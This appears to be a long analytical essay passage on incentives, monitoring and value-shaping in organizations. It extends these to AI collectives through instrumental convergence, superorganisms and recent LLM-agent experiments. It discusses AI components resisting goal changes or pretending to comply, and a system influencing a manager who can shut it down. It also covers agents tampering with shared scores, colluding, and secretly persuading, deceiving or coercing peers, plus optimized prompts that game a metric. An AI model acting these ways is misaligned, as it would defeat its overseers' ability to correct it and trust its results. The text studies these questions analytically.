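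Rewards and motivation can also reinforce each other. For *No Margin, No Mission?* (2014), Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack recruited hairdressers and barbers in Lusaka to sell condoms for a public health organization. Some earned a commission and others earned stars on a chart displayed in their shop. Those who earned stars sold about twice as many condoms as the rest, and the stars worked best on people who cared about the cause. The commission didn't noticeably weaken anyone's motivation.

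Monitoring raises a similar problem. Ouchi argued that open surveillance offends people's sense of autonomy, so they do only what they must and then need more surveillance. A 2006 experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld supported this. A principal could force an agent to hand over a minimum amount, and most agents gave less when the principal imposed the minimum. Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 and found smaller effects, which usually did not outweigh the benefit of control.

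Culture can reduce the pay needed to motivate people even if it doesn't change what they want. Kets (2021), in *Organizational Design*, models a team whose members are unsure whether the others will work. Suppose a two-person project is certain to succeed if both work, but has a 40% chance if one slacks and a 16% chance if both do. Each member will work only if doing so raises his expected pay by at least 1. If he is sure that his colleague will work, his own effort raises the chance of success by 60 percentage points, so a bonus of 1.67 for success is enough. If he is sure that his colleague will slack, his effort adds only 24 points, so he needs a bonus of 4.17.

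Stories about how hard people work here can therefore save money if everyone believes them. But a team whose members all believe nobody works hard needs a bigger bonus than a team with no common view. In the model, new stories that conflict with the old ones can also make members less sure of one another, so changing a culture may raise the cost of incentives.

Over a longer period, pay may also affect how many people are intrinsically motivated. *Markets Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation* (Besley and Ghatak, 2016) models a workforce in which rewards influence which attitudes spread, until either all workers are intrinsically motivated or all are selfish.

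### What strong shared values cost

In a clan, colleagues judge one another by signs too subtle to write down. This takes few resources, but it rewards members for pleasing whoever judges them. Canice Prendergast analysed this problem in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993).

At a hypothetical firm, an analyst must report whether a rival is about to launch a product. Either answer is equally likely beforehand. His manager's hunch is right 70% of the time, and the analyst would be right 80% of the time after a week of research. The truth won't come out for years, so the manager pays him a bonus of 100 if his report agrees with her hunch. If he doesn't know her hunch, research raises his chance of agreeing with her from 50% to 62%, which adds 12 to his expected bonus. If he knows it, he can be sure of the bonus by repeating it, so he does no research and the firm is right 70% of the time instead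 of 80%.

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to drop the bonus. The analyst can then report honestly, but he has no financial reason to do the research. This problem comes from pay, so it would be solved if the analyst cared about getting the answer right. It would get worse if he had learned to care mainly about his colleagues' approval, because he would have a reason to agree with them even on a fixed salary.

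Training may also make members loyal to their own unit, and this loyalty can conflict with the interests of the whole organization. Ouchi expected trainees to identify with their trainer or department, and to pursue the organization's goals mainly for that reason. Lorenz Goette, David Huffman and Stephan Meier (2006) found loyalty to the unit among Swiss Army officer candidates who had been randomly assigned to platoons. After three weeks, candidates cooperated more with members of their own platoon than with members of others. They were also readier to punish someone who had let down a platoon-mate, though they showed no hostility to outsiders. Because the assignment was random, these results can't be explained by like-minded people choosing the same platoon.

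Members who share values may also police each other harder than a manager would. James Barker's *Tightening the Iron Cage* (1993) describes a small American circuit-board manufacturer, which he called ISE, after it replaced its supervisors with self-managing teams. The teams first agreed on values, such as taking personal responsibility for shipping orders on time. When new workers arrived who had not taken part in those discussions, the existing members turned the values into rules. One team decided to dismiss anyone who came in late a third time and had done nothing to fix the problem. A worker told Barker that he used to be able to chat when the boss was away, but now the whole team was watching him.

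Crozier's French foremen were more lenient, but a foreman's leniency mostly harms his employer. At ISE, the late worker's teammates had to make up the lost time. Barker's study covers one firm and relies on observation and interviews, so it can't show how often teams become stricter than managers. But it fits Ouchi's remark that a clan "may in fact be more directive" than prices or rules.

### When shaping values is worth its cost

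The case for teaching values is strongest when most of these conditions hold:

- Managers can't measure results well and don't know exactly what conduct produces them, or paying for what they can measure would draw effort away from the rest.
- Few applicants already have the right values, or the collective can't tell them from people who pretend to.
- Members stay long enough to repay the cost of teaching them. (This matters less if a trained member can be copied, as software can.)
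- The goal is likely to outlast the training, because committed members resist a change of mission.
- Members become attached to the purpose itself more than to their unit or their boss, and remain willing to report bad news.
- The collective can survive a few members who only pretend to share its values, or can check for them without spoiling the motivation of the others.

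## The argument that AI collectives would converge on shaping their members

None of those conditions is specific to humans, so a collective of AI agents might meet them too. The argument that such a collective would come to shape its members builds on an older argument about a single AI system and its own future.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost any advanced system able to rewrite itself would protect its goals from change. He calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that appears unless designers counteract it. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to want to burn them, it would act against its current goals, so it has a reason to guard against the change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this "goal-content integrity"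 and lists it among the intermediate goals in his instrumental convergence thesis. The term covers only final goals, since any sensible agent revises its intermediate goals when it learns something new.

A system made of many components depends on them much as it depends on its future self, because their goals when they act will affect whether it achieves its own. A future self will keep the system's present goal unless something goes wrong, but a component may have had a different goal all along. Bringing it into line can therefore mean changing its goal rather than preserving it. A component with final goals of its own has the same reason as the book lover to resist that change.

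Omohundro mentioned components only briefly in the talk, observing that when a system of many parts behaves irrationally, the cause is often a conflict between parts that are each rational. Suppose three components vote on where a delivery robot should wait for its next job.

| Component | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Memphis | New York | Chicago |
| B | New York | Chicago | Memphis |
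| C | Chicago | Memphis | New York |

A majority of the robot's components prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Each component's ranking is consistent, but the robot could still drive in circles until its battery ran out. The problem disappears if component C adopts component A's ranking, or if A alone decides, which doesn't change any component's preferences.

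Omohundro's slides *Co-opetition in Biology, Economics, and AI* (2009) extend the point to nature and society, where each level of organization needs some way to make its parts cooperate. Bodies have immune systems to deal with cancer, and societies have police and courts to deal with criminals.

Applied to AI collectives, the argument has five premises:

1. The system as a whole pursues a goal.
2. Its success depends on members whose conduct could diverge from that goal.
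3. For most goals, reducing this divergence raises the chance of success.
4. The system can shape its members' incentives or values for less than the gain is worth.
5. The system recognizes this and acts on it.

### Whether there is a common goal, and whether members would depart from it

Many AI organizations may not satisfy the first premise. Suppose one agent translates reports, another summarizes them and a third files the summaries. If the translator starts producing nonsense and the other two keep summarizing and filing it, nothing in the system is working to keep the records accurate. List and Pettit's group agents, by contrast, keep pursuing their goals when circumstances change.

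Heylighen (2026) makes a more general objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He argues that living things have goals because they must keep rebuilding themselves or die, and that natural selection has given them preferences that help them do so. Language models don't maintain themselves in this way, and they take their goals from users' prompts, so he concludes that they have no drive of their own to survive, dominate or compete for resources.

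This is a good reason not to expect a language model to care about survival for its own sake. But the argument about collectives only requires that the system pursue some goal, whatever its source, for long enough to run into trouble with its members. The Forest Service got its purposes from Congress and still shaped its rangers. The goal doesn't have to belong to the group either. If one agent plans the work and assigns it to others, the planner can be the only one with the goal, and its relationship to the others is then that of an ordinary principal to its agents.

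Members can have conflicting goals even when they are all copies of one model and start with the same values, which is the case where the second premise looks weakest. If each copy wants its own score to be high, the copies want different things. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, discusses this problem for emulations, meaning software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain. Suppose an emulation cares only about its own future selves and is about to split into two copies. It cares about both equally, but each copy will care only about itself. The emulation therefore has a reason to change its values before it splits, so that the copies will care about each other.

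Copies can also diverge as they work. One may spend a week reading customer complaints while another reads the accounts, and a third may come across a web page written to mislead it.

Even members who agree with one another may not serve the goal their designers intended. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, warn that agents that pass every test individually can drift into collusion when they interact, for example by dividing up a market instead of competing. They propose a "governance graph", a formal map of who may do what, what others can observe, and which actions are rewarded or penalized. These rules are meant to keep the agents serving human purposes, but an AI collective could use the same tools to make its members serve its own.

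### Whether shaping members pays

How much a collective gains from reducing divergence depends on how its members' tasks are connected. Suppose a job passes through twenty components and fails if any one of them fails. If each component succeeds 95% of the time, the job succeeds 36% of the time. If each succeeds 99% of the time, that rises to 82%. If a successful job is worth $100, the improvement is worth an average of $46 per job, so shaping the components is worthwhile if it costs less than about $2.30 per component per job.

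Now suppose instead that three components each attempt the whole job, and that correct answers are easy to recognize. If each component succeeds 95% of the time and they fail independently, all three fail only once in 8,000 jobs, so better-behaved components would add almost nothing. Training them alike could even make joint failures more common, because components with the same blind spot tend to fail on the same jobs. The third premise is therefore much more plausible for collectives that divide up their work than for those that duplicate it.

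Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, suggest that members can get in one another's way even when their goals aren't opposed. Alexander Turner and colleagues had defined an agent's power as roughly how well it can do from its current position, averaged over many possible final goals. Other researchers extended this measure to several agents in simulated environments. They found that agents with unrelated final goals tended to compete over positions that were useful for almost any goal, unless the researchers deliberately aligned their final goals. In an AI organization, a component that writes code and one that answers customers might compete for computing time in the same way. But the experiments used simple environments and random goals, and the components of a real system are usually designed to work together, so the results can't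 show how often those components would conflict.

The usual objection to the fourth premise is that a collective doesn't need to persuade a wayward component, because it can delete the component and start a new copy. Suppose starting a new copy and letting it catch up takes 2 units of effort. Each attempt to persuade the old copy takes 5 units and works 60% of the time, so persuading it takes 8.3 units on average if the collective keeps trying until it succeeds. The collective should then replace the old copy. But if the old copy holds unfinished work worth 20 units that a new copy couldn't recover, replacing it takes 22 units in total, and the collective should persuade it instead. A firm has a similar reason to argue with an experienced engineer but simply replace a temporary clerk.

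This objection affects which methods the argument predicts more than whether it predicts any. Replacing a component is selection. Rewriting the instructions that set its goals is value shaping, but it takes a few seconds instead of ten weeks of basic training. Only a collective that controls its models' internal parameters can retrain them. A component with no authority to edit or delete other components can only send them messages, so it is most likely to turn to persuasion, deception or threats.

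A component may also resist being shaped. Pierucci and colleagues cite tests in which larger language models opposed changes to their values more than smaller ones did. Resistance makes a component harder to shape, especially if it pretends to go along. But Bostrom allows that an agent might change its own final goals to win others' trust. For example, it might come to value keeping promises for its own sake, and let its partners verify this, because they would otherwise refuse to deal with it.

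### From what would help to what a system does

Even if the first four premises hold, it doesn't follow that the system would act on them. Most of the recent philosophical debate about instrumental convergence concerns this step.

An early formal model leaves no gap between what would help an agent and what it does. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the world into regions and let the agent's utility be the sum

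*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ),

where *s*ᵢ is the final state of region *i*. If *U*ᵢ is constant, the agent doesn't care what happens in that region. It may still act there to gain resources for use elsewhere. Solar panels, for instance, cost energy to build but pay it back later. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent indifferent to a region never does worse by adding a plan that pays for itself in this way, provided the plan uses only resources that would otherwise lie idle.

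One can treat a component's values as such a region. If resetting the component uses 3 units of spare computing time now and saves 5 later, a system that doesn't care what its components value loses nothing by resetting it and gains if it has a use for the extra time. In this model, a system leaves its components' values alone only if it cares about them or gains too little by changing them.

The result depends on the assumption that the agent always takes the available action that ranks highest under a single utility function. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this kind of reasoning conflates two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of possible goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of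 his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law.

Thorstad's main target is the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. He argues that slightly wrong goals wouldn't make a system that dangerous. A system that placed a little too much weight on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would have to place far too little weight on avoiding human disempowerment, or so much weight on something else that it outweighed the harm. Thorstad doubts that errors in training would go that far. To illustrate, he told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would infect everybody with tumours to speed up its research,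 it refused and gave moral reasons. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do in the middle of a long task, though it does show that the model recognized the objection.

Thorstad's distinction weakens the case for harsh methods more than the case for mild ones. A manager with ordinary scruples will willingly pay a bonus or check a report, and an AI system with similar scruples might do the same. A system would have to care less about honesty or about its members to deceive them or wear down their capacity to object. Its choice of methods also depends on whether it thinks its members can be wronged. For example, it might refuse to lie to a person but readily delete a copy of itself.

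Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds that the convergence thesis is partly true but of limited use for prediction. He models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events to one of finitely many outcomes. To represent ignorance of the agent's final goals, he draws its utility for each outcome at random, in a way that favours no outcome and rules out no set of preferences. Roughly, a goal is convergent if an agent with random preferences would more likely than not pursue it.

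An example shows why shaping members might be such a goal. Suppose a collective with unruly members can bring about any of three outcomes, and training them would use no resources and make three more outcomes possible. The training does no harm whatever the collective wants, and it helps in half of all cases, when the collective's favourite of the six outcomes is one of the new ones.

Training can also close off options, however, since committed members resist a change of mission. Imagine that only three outcomes are possible, and the collective values the best at 1, the second-best at *m* and the worst at 0. Rigidly trained members will produce one particular outcome for certain. Flexible members will produce whichever outcome the collective chooses 70% of the time and one of the three at random otherwise, which is worth

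0.7 + 0.3·(1 + *m* + 0)/3 = 0.8 + 0.1·*m*.

Rigid members are better if they happen to produce the collective's favourite outcome, and flexible members are better if the rigid ones produce its least favourite. If the rigid members produce the second-best outcome, flexible members are better only when *m* is below 0.89. Whether most collectives should prefer flexible members therefore depends on how close second-best outcomes usually come to the best, which one can't know without knowing something about the collectives' goals.

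Tarsney proves that this problem is general, because no measure of power that counts as a convergent goal can rank every pair of options an agent might face. The thesis supports more predictions when an agent could gain almost complete power. In the example, if flexible members produced the chosen outcome 99% of the time instead of 70%, they would be better in the second-best case for nearly any value of *m*. The argument about AI collectives is therefore stronger for a hypothetical collective with great power than for five agents repairing a website. Tarsney's results also assume that agents maximize expected utility, which he acknowledges is a substantial assumption.

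Heylighen goes further and rejects convergence altogether. He argues that so many variables interact in a realistic setting that no computer could work out which action maximizes a utility function. But a system can notice that one component keeps returning late work without doing that calculation. Omohundro also describes full rationality as too demanding in his slides and expects systems to use shortcuts. A system using shortcuts may still pay, check and replace its members, though probably not in the best way.

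Heylighen also points out that language models absorb human values from their training text. That text includes moral objections to manipulating people, but also a great deal of management advice. An AI system might therefore praise, threaten or inspire its components because that is how managers behave in its training data. This would look like convergence, but it would be weak evidence of how AI systems trained on other data would behave.

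### How binding members could spread without a plan

A collective could also come to bind its members tightly without recognizing the advantage of doing so. If collectives that bind their members grow faster or last longer, and new collectives copy the successful ones, the practice will spread. Suppose 1% of AI organizations bind their members, and their number grows 10% faster each month than the number of those that don't. They would make up half of all AI organizations after about four years. If binding members slowed growth as much as it helped, they would stay at 1%.

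Shulman argues in detail that brain emulations would face this kind of selection. He expects it to favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could save an emulation at its most alert, start a copy for each short task and delete that copy afterwards. It could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best pupils. Emulations that feared deletion would try to escape such treatment. If copying drove wages down to the cost of running a computer, he argues, even a modest productivity advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for hardware.

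The same methods would produce loyalty. Before using an emulation widely, the group could test copies of it in staged situations and inspect their software. It could then delete each working copy before experience changed its values and start another from a saved version.

In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that species and human organizations often achieve strong loyalty in small groups, such as teams, but much less in large ones, such as nations. Copies that adapt to different jobs may also develop different values, and detecting and removing those differences could be expensive. A group could avoid this by constantly returning to one saved version, but it would lose what its copies had learned on the job. Hanson thought that property rights, contracts and trade could deliver most of the same gains more cheaply. For example, an emulation could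 agree before being copied that each copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer.

Hanson makes a strong case against very large superorganisms, but his case is weaker for collectives of moderate size, where many workers can be copies of one trained model. He grants that such workers would find it somewhat easier to share values. Because emulations do not exist, neither writer had data on them.

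For present AI organizations, the selection would mostly come from developers and customers, who copy arrangements that finish their tasks and drop the rest. That could favour collectives that bind their members tightly, but it could also favour ones that are cheap or easy to inspect. Selection also works inside a collective. If a planner makes more copies of whichever component scores highest, and one has learned to inflate its score, copies of that component will fill the system, much as cancer cells multiply at the body's expense. Tightly bound collectives will spread only if selection between collectives is strong enough to outweigh this effect.

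### Keeping a goal for millions of years

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that an institution run by AI could pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every relevant job at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They claim only that such an institution is feasible, and mostly don't address how likely anyone is to create one. They also expect that, with enough time and effort, people could learn to give AI systems the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

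Human institutions drift partly because their founders die and their successors see things differently. An AI institution could store the founding minds exactly, with error correction and copies in many places. If AI systems, like people, held their values as a mixture of habits and intuitions, experience could still alter those values, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting systems often. For a difficult decision, the institution could start several copies with the original values, give each one different information and let them argue. Systems that needed a long memory could work under less experienced supervisors, who would test them repeatedly.

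If drift is random, voting also helps. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of having drifted far enough to judge a question wrongly. If eleven systems vote independently, the majority is wrong only about three times in 10,000. The protection disappears if the same experience misleads all of them. Votes on connected questions can also be inconsistent, as in the example of the three judges, so the institution would need rules for settling such conflicts.

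As a last resort, the institution could keep its systems away from any information or argument that might change their values. At the extreme, it would halt philosophy and perhaps technological progress too. This would leave its members unable to question what the institution had taught them, which counts as indoctrination under the test that combines method and outcome. A collective that can't learn would probably fall behind its rivals, which is why the scenario depends so heavily on the institution already dominating the world.

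### Four kinds of collective

Because the argument depends on where divergence comes from and what it costs to correct, it predicts different methods for different collectives.

| Collective | Main source of divergence | Methods the argument predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies with one shared score | Mistakes and drift | Resets, cross-checks and better communication |
| Copies with separate scores | Scores that reward different things | New scoring rules and monitoring |
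| Agents from competing companies | Owners with different interests | Contracts, audits, choice of partners and some persuasion |
| Humans and AIs together | All of these, plus people's own aims | Rewriting or replacing AIs; paying, monitoring, selecting and persuading people |

Members of Holmstrom's teams free ride because they have to divide the money they earn together. Copies of an AI with a shared score avoid this problem because each copy can receive the full score. Each then gains as much from its own effort as the collective does, so bonuses and lessons in loyalty would add little. If such a collective still put its members through something like indoctrination, the argument for convergence would explain it poorly.

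A shared score still leaves one serious problem, which is that members could tamper with it. Omohundro describes a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its goal is to maximize that number, it can change the number and stop playing chess. Ten copies rewarded by the same register would all benefit from the change, so none would have a reason to report the others, and people outside the collective would have to check the score.

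With separate scores, a copy may do well by making trouble for another. Suppose one copy writes code and a second tests it. The writer earns 10 points for finishing fast and 8 for working carefully, so it will work fast, even though this leaves a fault that loses the collective 6 points. If the collective deducts 3 points for any fault that the tester traces to the writer, fast work earns only 7 and the writer will be careful. Changing the rule takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to work on the writer's values. The collective must still watch the tester, who might agree to overlook faults in exchange for a favour, as in Tirole's example of the engineer and the worker. A shared score would remove that temptation, but in a large collective each copy would learn little from it about whether its own work had helped.

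When the agents belong to competing companies, none of them can reset or rewrite the others. A retailer's agent and a shipping firm's agent might form a collective to deliver goods on time, while each tries to keep more of the profit for its owner. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, agents like these trade only while they gain more by trading than by taking what they want in some other way. One would therefore expect them to use deposits, penalties and audits. Shulman suggests that distrustful rivals could inspect one another through joint teams of copies from each side. The rivals could limit the teams to short public messages and regularly return them to a saved state so that the copies couldn't carry secrets home. Shaping another agent's values would be difficult, since each company has good reason to protect its agent from outsiders, but an agent might still try to persuade or deceive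 the other side's agent.

Competing agents may also form a collective that harms everyone else. If several sellers' agents agree to keep prices high, each can gain by secretly undercutting the rest, so the cartel has to watch its members and punish those who defect.

In a team of people and AI systems, the cost of changing a member differs greatly between the two. Retraining a model might cost 100 times as much as teaching a person, but if the team runs 1,000 copies of the model, retraining costs a tenth as much per copy. The team also loses its investment in a person when she leaves. People have legal rights, and nobody can return them to an earlier state of mind. If the argument is right, a team directed by an AI system would rewrite or replace its software components, and would rely more on pay, monitoring, careful hiring and persuasion for the people. The exception would be a person with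 unusual authority. If one manager can shut the system down and nobody else can take her place, changing her mind could be worth more to the system than retraining every copy it runs.

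## How language-model agents respond to incentives and influence

A planner could try to shape its components through methods such as pay, persuasion, exposure to peers and retraining. Researchers have tried each of these on language models.

### A contract written into the prompt

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns Holmstrom's free-rider problem into a text game for two agents. Each agent must pick one of several options with visible values, but one of its options is unsafe and it can't tell which. Its partner can look up the unsafe option, but must pay a fee and give up the chance to earn points on an easy question of its own. The partner can then post a warning before both agents choose. The team succeeds if each agent picks its most valuable safe option.

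In one experiment a script controlled the partner, so that the team succeeded if the tested agent looked and failed if it didn't. Answering the easy question earned the agent 0.35 points. Looking cost a fee *k*, and the team's success was worth 1 point, of which the agent received a share *α*. Looking therefore paid only if

*α* − *k* > 0.35, that is, if *α* > 0.35 + *k*.

With a fee of 0.10 and a share of 0.40, an agent gets 0.30 by looking and 0.35 by answering its own question. Looking would bring the team 1 point at a total cost of 0.45, so the agent's interest conflicts with the team's.

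Each model made 3,015 decisions, under nine fees and a range of shares. For each fee, Malenfant found the share at which a model looked half the time and compared it with the formula. The average error was 0.013 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Nemotron looked in none of 405 decisions when looking would have lost it 0.05 points, and in 404 of 405 when looking would have gained it 0.05 points.

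Opus followed its incentives less closely than its average error suggests. It looked in 14.8% of decisions where looking would have lost it 0.05 points, but in 46.3% of all decisions where looking would have lost it any points. It must have looked more often when the loss was large than when it was small, which is the opposite of what an agent responding to the incentives would do. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 looked in 97.9% of the decisions where looking lost it points, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also looked more than half the time at every share.

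These models could nearly always work out which action had the higher payoff, so they had not misunderstood the incentives. In some of their explanations, they acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the partner away from the unsafe option. In terms of the linear contract, they behaved as if they already had some concern for the team's results. But that concern was not stable. When Malenfant removed the script and let two copies play the whole game, Fable looked in 55.6% of cases when looking was free but only 5.6% when it cost 0.15.

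### Paying the agent's owner

The company that runs an agent pays for the agent's computing, so it has a financial reason to economize. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies an agent that chooses which of two language models to use and how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) to spend on each question. The principal sees only how many answers are correct and pays the agent a share *α* of their value. The agent can therefore save money by secretly using a worse model.

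They describe a model's accuracy with the curve

accuracy = *M*·(1 − e^(−*g*·(*x* − *b*))),

where *x* is the number of tokens, *b* is the number spent before any answers appear, *M* is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and *g* is how fast it gets there. If each token costs *c*, the agent keeps adding tokens until one more would raise its share of the proceeds by less than *c*. It then compares the profit from each model.

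Sreenivas and Larson fitted this curve to two of Meta's Llama models on a set of mathematics problems. The smaller model can reach 50% accuracy and the larger one 82%, but in their example the larger one costs four times as much per token. The fitted values imply the following results if answering every question correctly is worth 100 in total.

| Agent's share | Profit with small model | Profit with large model | Accuracy the principal gets | What the principal keeps |
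|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 43% | 37 |
| 0.37 | 14.1 | 14.2 | 71% | 44 |
| 0.50 | 20.3 | 23.6 | 74% | 37 |

The agent switches to the large model at a share of about 0.367. The principal does best to pay just enough to cause the switch, because paying more adds little accuracy.

They then tested whether an agent could learn this behavior by trial and error. The agent was a bandit algorithm, a simple program that tries options and keeps a running estimate of each one's reward. After 2,000 rounds, it switched at a share of 0.409. Its switching points for other pairs of models were mostly within 10–15% of the predictions. A second bandit algorithm learned to offer close to the best share.

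The language models in this experiment only answered the questions, while a program built to increase its reward made the choices. The experiment therefore shows that contracts work on that kind of program. In a smaller test, three language models made the choices instead. They received a prompt with instructions to maximize profit and the results of the last 20 rounds. They chose the large model more often as their share rose, but they switched less sharply than the theory predicts and spent fewer tokens than would have earned them the most profit.

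### What a reward means to an agent that keeps no earnings

None of these agents could spend what it earned. Malenfant's models pursued a score because the researcher assigned it, so a model that followed the formula was carrying out an instruction. A shared score would remove the conflict between an agent and its team, but agents with different owners, or trained on separate results, don't share a score.

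*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes rewarding agents with resources such as computing time, memory and permission to use tools. Su counts a reward as an incentive only if the principal controls it, it depends on checked results, and it affects what the agent can do or gain.

Su tested whether prompt wording or extra computing improved success in 240 runs of two language models on 60 tasks with checkable answers. Adding promises of rewards and similar language to the prompt had no detectable effect. Allocating more computing to hard tasks raised success on the hardest group from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Success per unit of cost therefore fell by about two thirds, which may be acceptable when failure has serious consequences.

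More computing makes an agent more capable but not necessarily more willing, just as a ranger who gets a truck can inspect more slopes without being more motivated. In a separate simulation by Su, letting agents earn resources through good work more than doubled the return on computing. But Su programmed the simulated agents to try harder when rewarded, so the simulation can't show that language models would.

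Stated points changed behavior in Malenfant's experiment, but Su found no effect from promises. A likely explanation is that the points in Malenfant's game determined which of two actions was better, while Su's models had only one goal, to complete the task, and may already have been pursuing it as well as they could. With only 240 runs, Su could also have missed a modest effect.

A score can also affect agents when someone uses it to choose their instructions. In Malenfant's original game, the option with the highest visible value was always unsafe, though the prompts didn't mention this. Malenfant used a program called GEPA to rewrite the agents' instructions repeatedly and keep the versions that scored well. For Muse, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate of looking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new instructions told agents to avoid the most valuable option and take the next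 one.

Muse's success rate fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke the link between value and danger, and to zero when Malenfant reversed it. The program had raised the measured result without producing the effort that the result was meant to indicate. Before these changes, anyone who saw only the team's success rate would have thought the agents were cooperating perfectly.

Malenfant's remedy was to test instructions on sets of cases that looked identical but had different unsafe options, so no rule based on visible values could pass them all. An agent got credit for looking only if this led to a better result in every version. With instructions chosen this way, Muse looked every time and the team always succeeded, even after the link was gone. Few managers of people can use this method, because the designer must know the hidden facts and be able to replay the game with different choices.

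### Persuading a peer to change its research

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested what an agent can do with messages when it can't pay or edit another agent. In one setting, two agents of equal standing worked on a research project adapted from an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2026) on weak-to-strong generalization, the problem of training a strong model with help from a weaker, less reliable one.

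The two agents took turns for up to 16 sessions. They had the same files, a program that scored their results, and a forum where they could post findings. Each began with its own line of research. In the comparison runs, both pursued their work. In the other runs, one agent also had a secret instruction to make its peer switch to a particular alternative line of research. It had no private channel to the peer, so it could influence the peer only through its forum posts and how it presented its own results. It was told to stay plausible as a colleague and not to invent facts, and in some runs it was also given a list of rhetorical tactics.

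There were three versions of the task:

- The peer was testing whether to give more weight to training examples that the models were confident about, and the influencer tried to interest it in the strong model's internal workings.
- The peer had a promising but noisy early result, and the influencer tried to make it doubt that result and switch to another method.
- The peer was free to explore several ideas, and the influencer tried to draw it into a single narrow one.

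Another language model rated, from 0 to 1, how far the peer's work had moved towards the influencer's alternative. Smith and colleagues counted a rating of 0.5 or more as a change of direction. The secret instruction raised the rate of such changes by 21.36 percentage points on average. The increase exceeded 62 points when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to redirect another copy of itself. Of 23 pairs of models, 12 showed a clear increase and none showed a clear decrease, though several models had little effect on any peer.

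In a pilot with one pair of models, the peer changed direction more often in longer runs. It did so in 3 of 15 runs (20%) that lasted 8 sessions and in about 64% of runs that lasted 16.

Colleagues with no hidden aim also influence each other, but the comparison runs account for this, so the result is good evidence that the instruction caused the changes. The size of the effect is less certain because it depends on one model's ratings, which human annotators checked in the study's other settings but not in this one. Changing direction is not always a mistake, and it need not involve a change in values. For example, a researcher who comes to believe that another method is more promising still wants to solve the problem.

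In three further settings, where one agent reviewed another's proposal, instructions to persuade, deceive or coerce raised approval by 18.94, 31.20 and 5.72 percentage points respectively.

Influence could also leave both sides worse off. In another setting, two agents arranged a meeting for their users. Telling one agent, the influencer, to persuade the other raised the share of negotiations that ended with the influencer's preferred time from 2.7% to 36.3%. But 34.9% of the negotiations with these instructions ended with no meeting, usually because the influencer turned down a compromise. A collective whose members must agree on a plan could lose more from such failures than it gains from persuasion.

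Smith and colleagues told the influencer to exert influence in all these experiments, and in the research setting they told it that redirecting its peer was its only job. The results therefore show what agents can do when instructed, but not how often they would try to influence others unasked. Even with instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of the reviewing runs in which it was supposed to coerce the other agent. This fits Thorstad's point that an agent may decline to use a means that would serve its goal.

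### Living among other agents

Much of human socialization happens without instruction, as newcomers copy their colleagues and notice what earns approval. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for the same process on Moltbook, a social network where language-model agents post, comment and vote. Moltbook had about 2.6 million registered agents, far more than any laboratory population.

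They converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that posts on similar subjects have similar numbers. They then compared the first and second halves of each agent's posts, leaving out agents with fewer than ten posts. Most agents changed only modestly, and those that posted most changed least. The changes had no common direction, and agents were as likely to move away from the network's average as towards it.

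In a second test, Li and colleagues examined whether approval, in the form of votes, taught agents what to write. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the most favourable votes and the three with the least, and checked which group the agent's next ten posts resembled more. On average, the next posts did not move towards the popular ones, and the results looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

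They also compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. Its writing did not become more similar to the post it had commented on. No lasting group of influential agents formed either.

This is strong evidence that large numbers and frequent contact are not enough to make agents alike. But the tests mainly measure subject matter and word choice. Two agents could adopt the same norm, such as admitting mistakes, while one kept writing about software and the other about poetry. The number of registered agents also exaggerates how active the network was, since at tens of thousands of posts a day, the average agent posted less than once a month.

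Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues found the opposite in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025): whole groups of language-model agents settled on a single name, even though they interacted only in pairs. The researchers put agents in groups of 24 to 200 and repeatedly paired them at random. Both agents in a pair chose a name from the same list, then saw each other's choice. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds and did not know that they belonged to a larger group.

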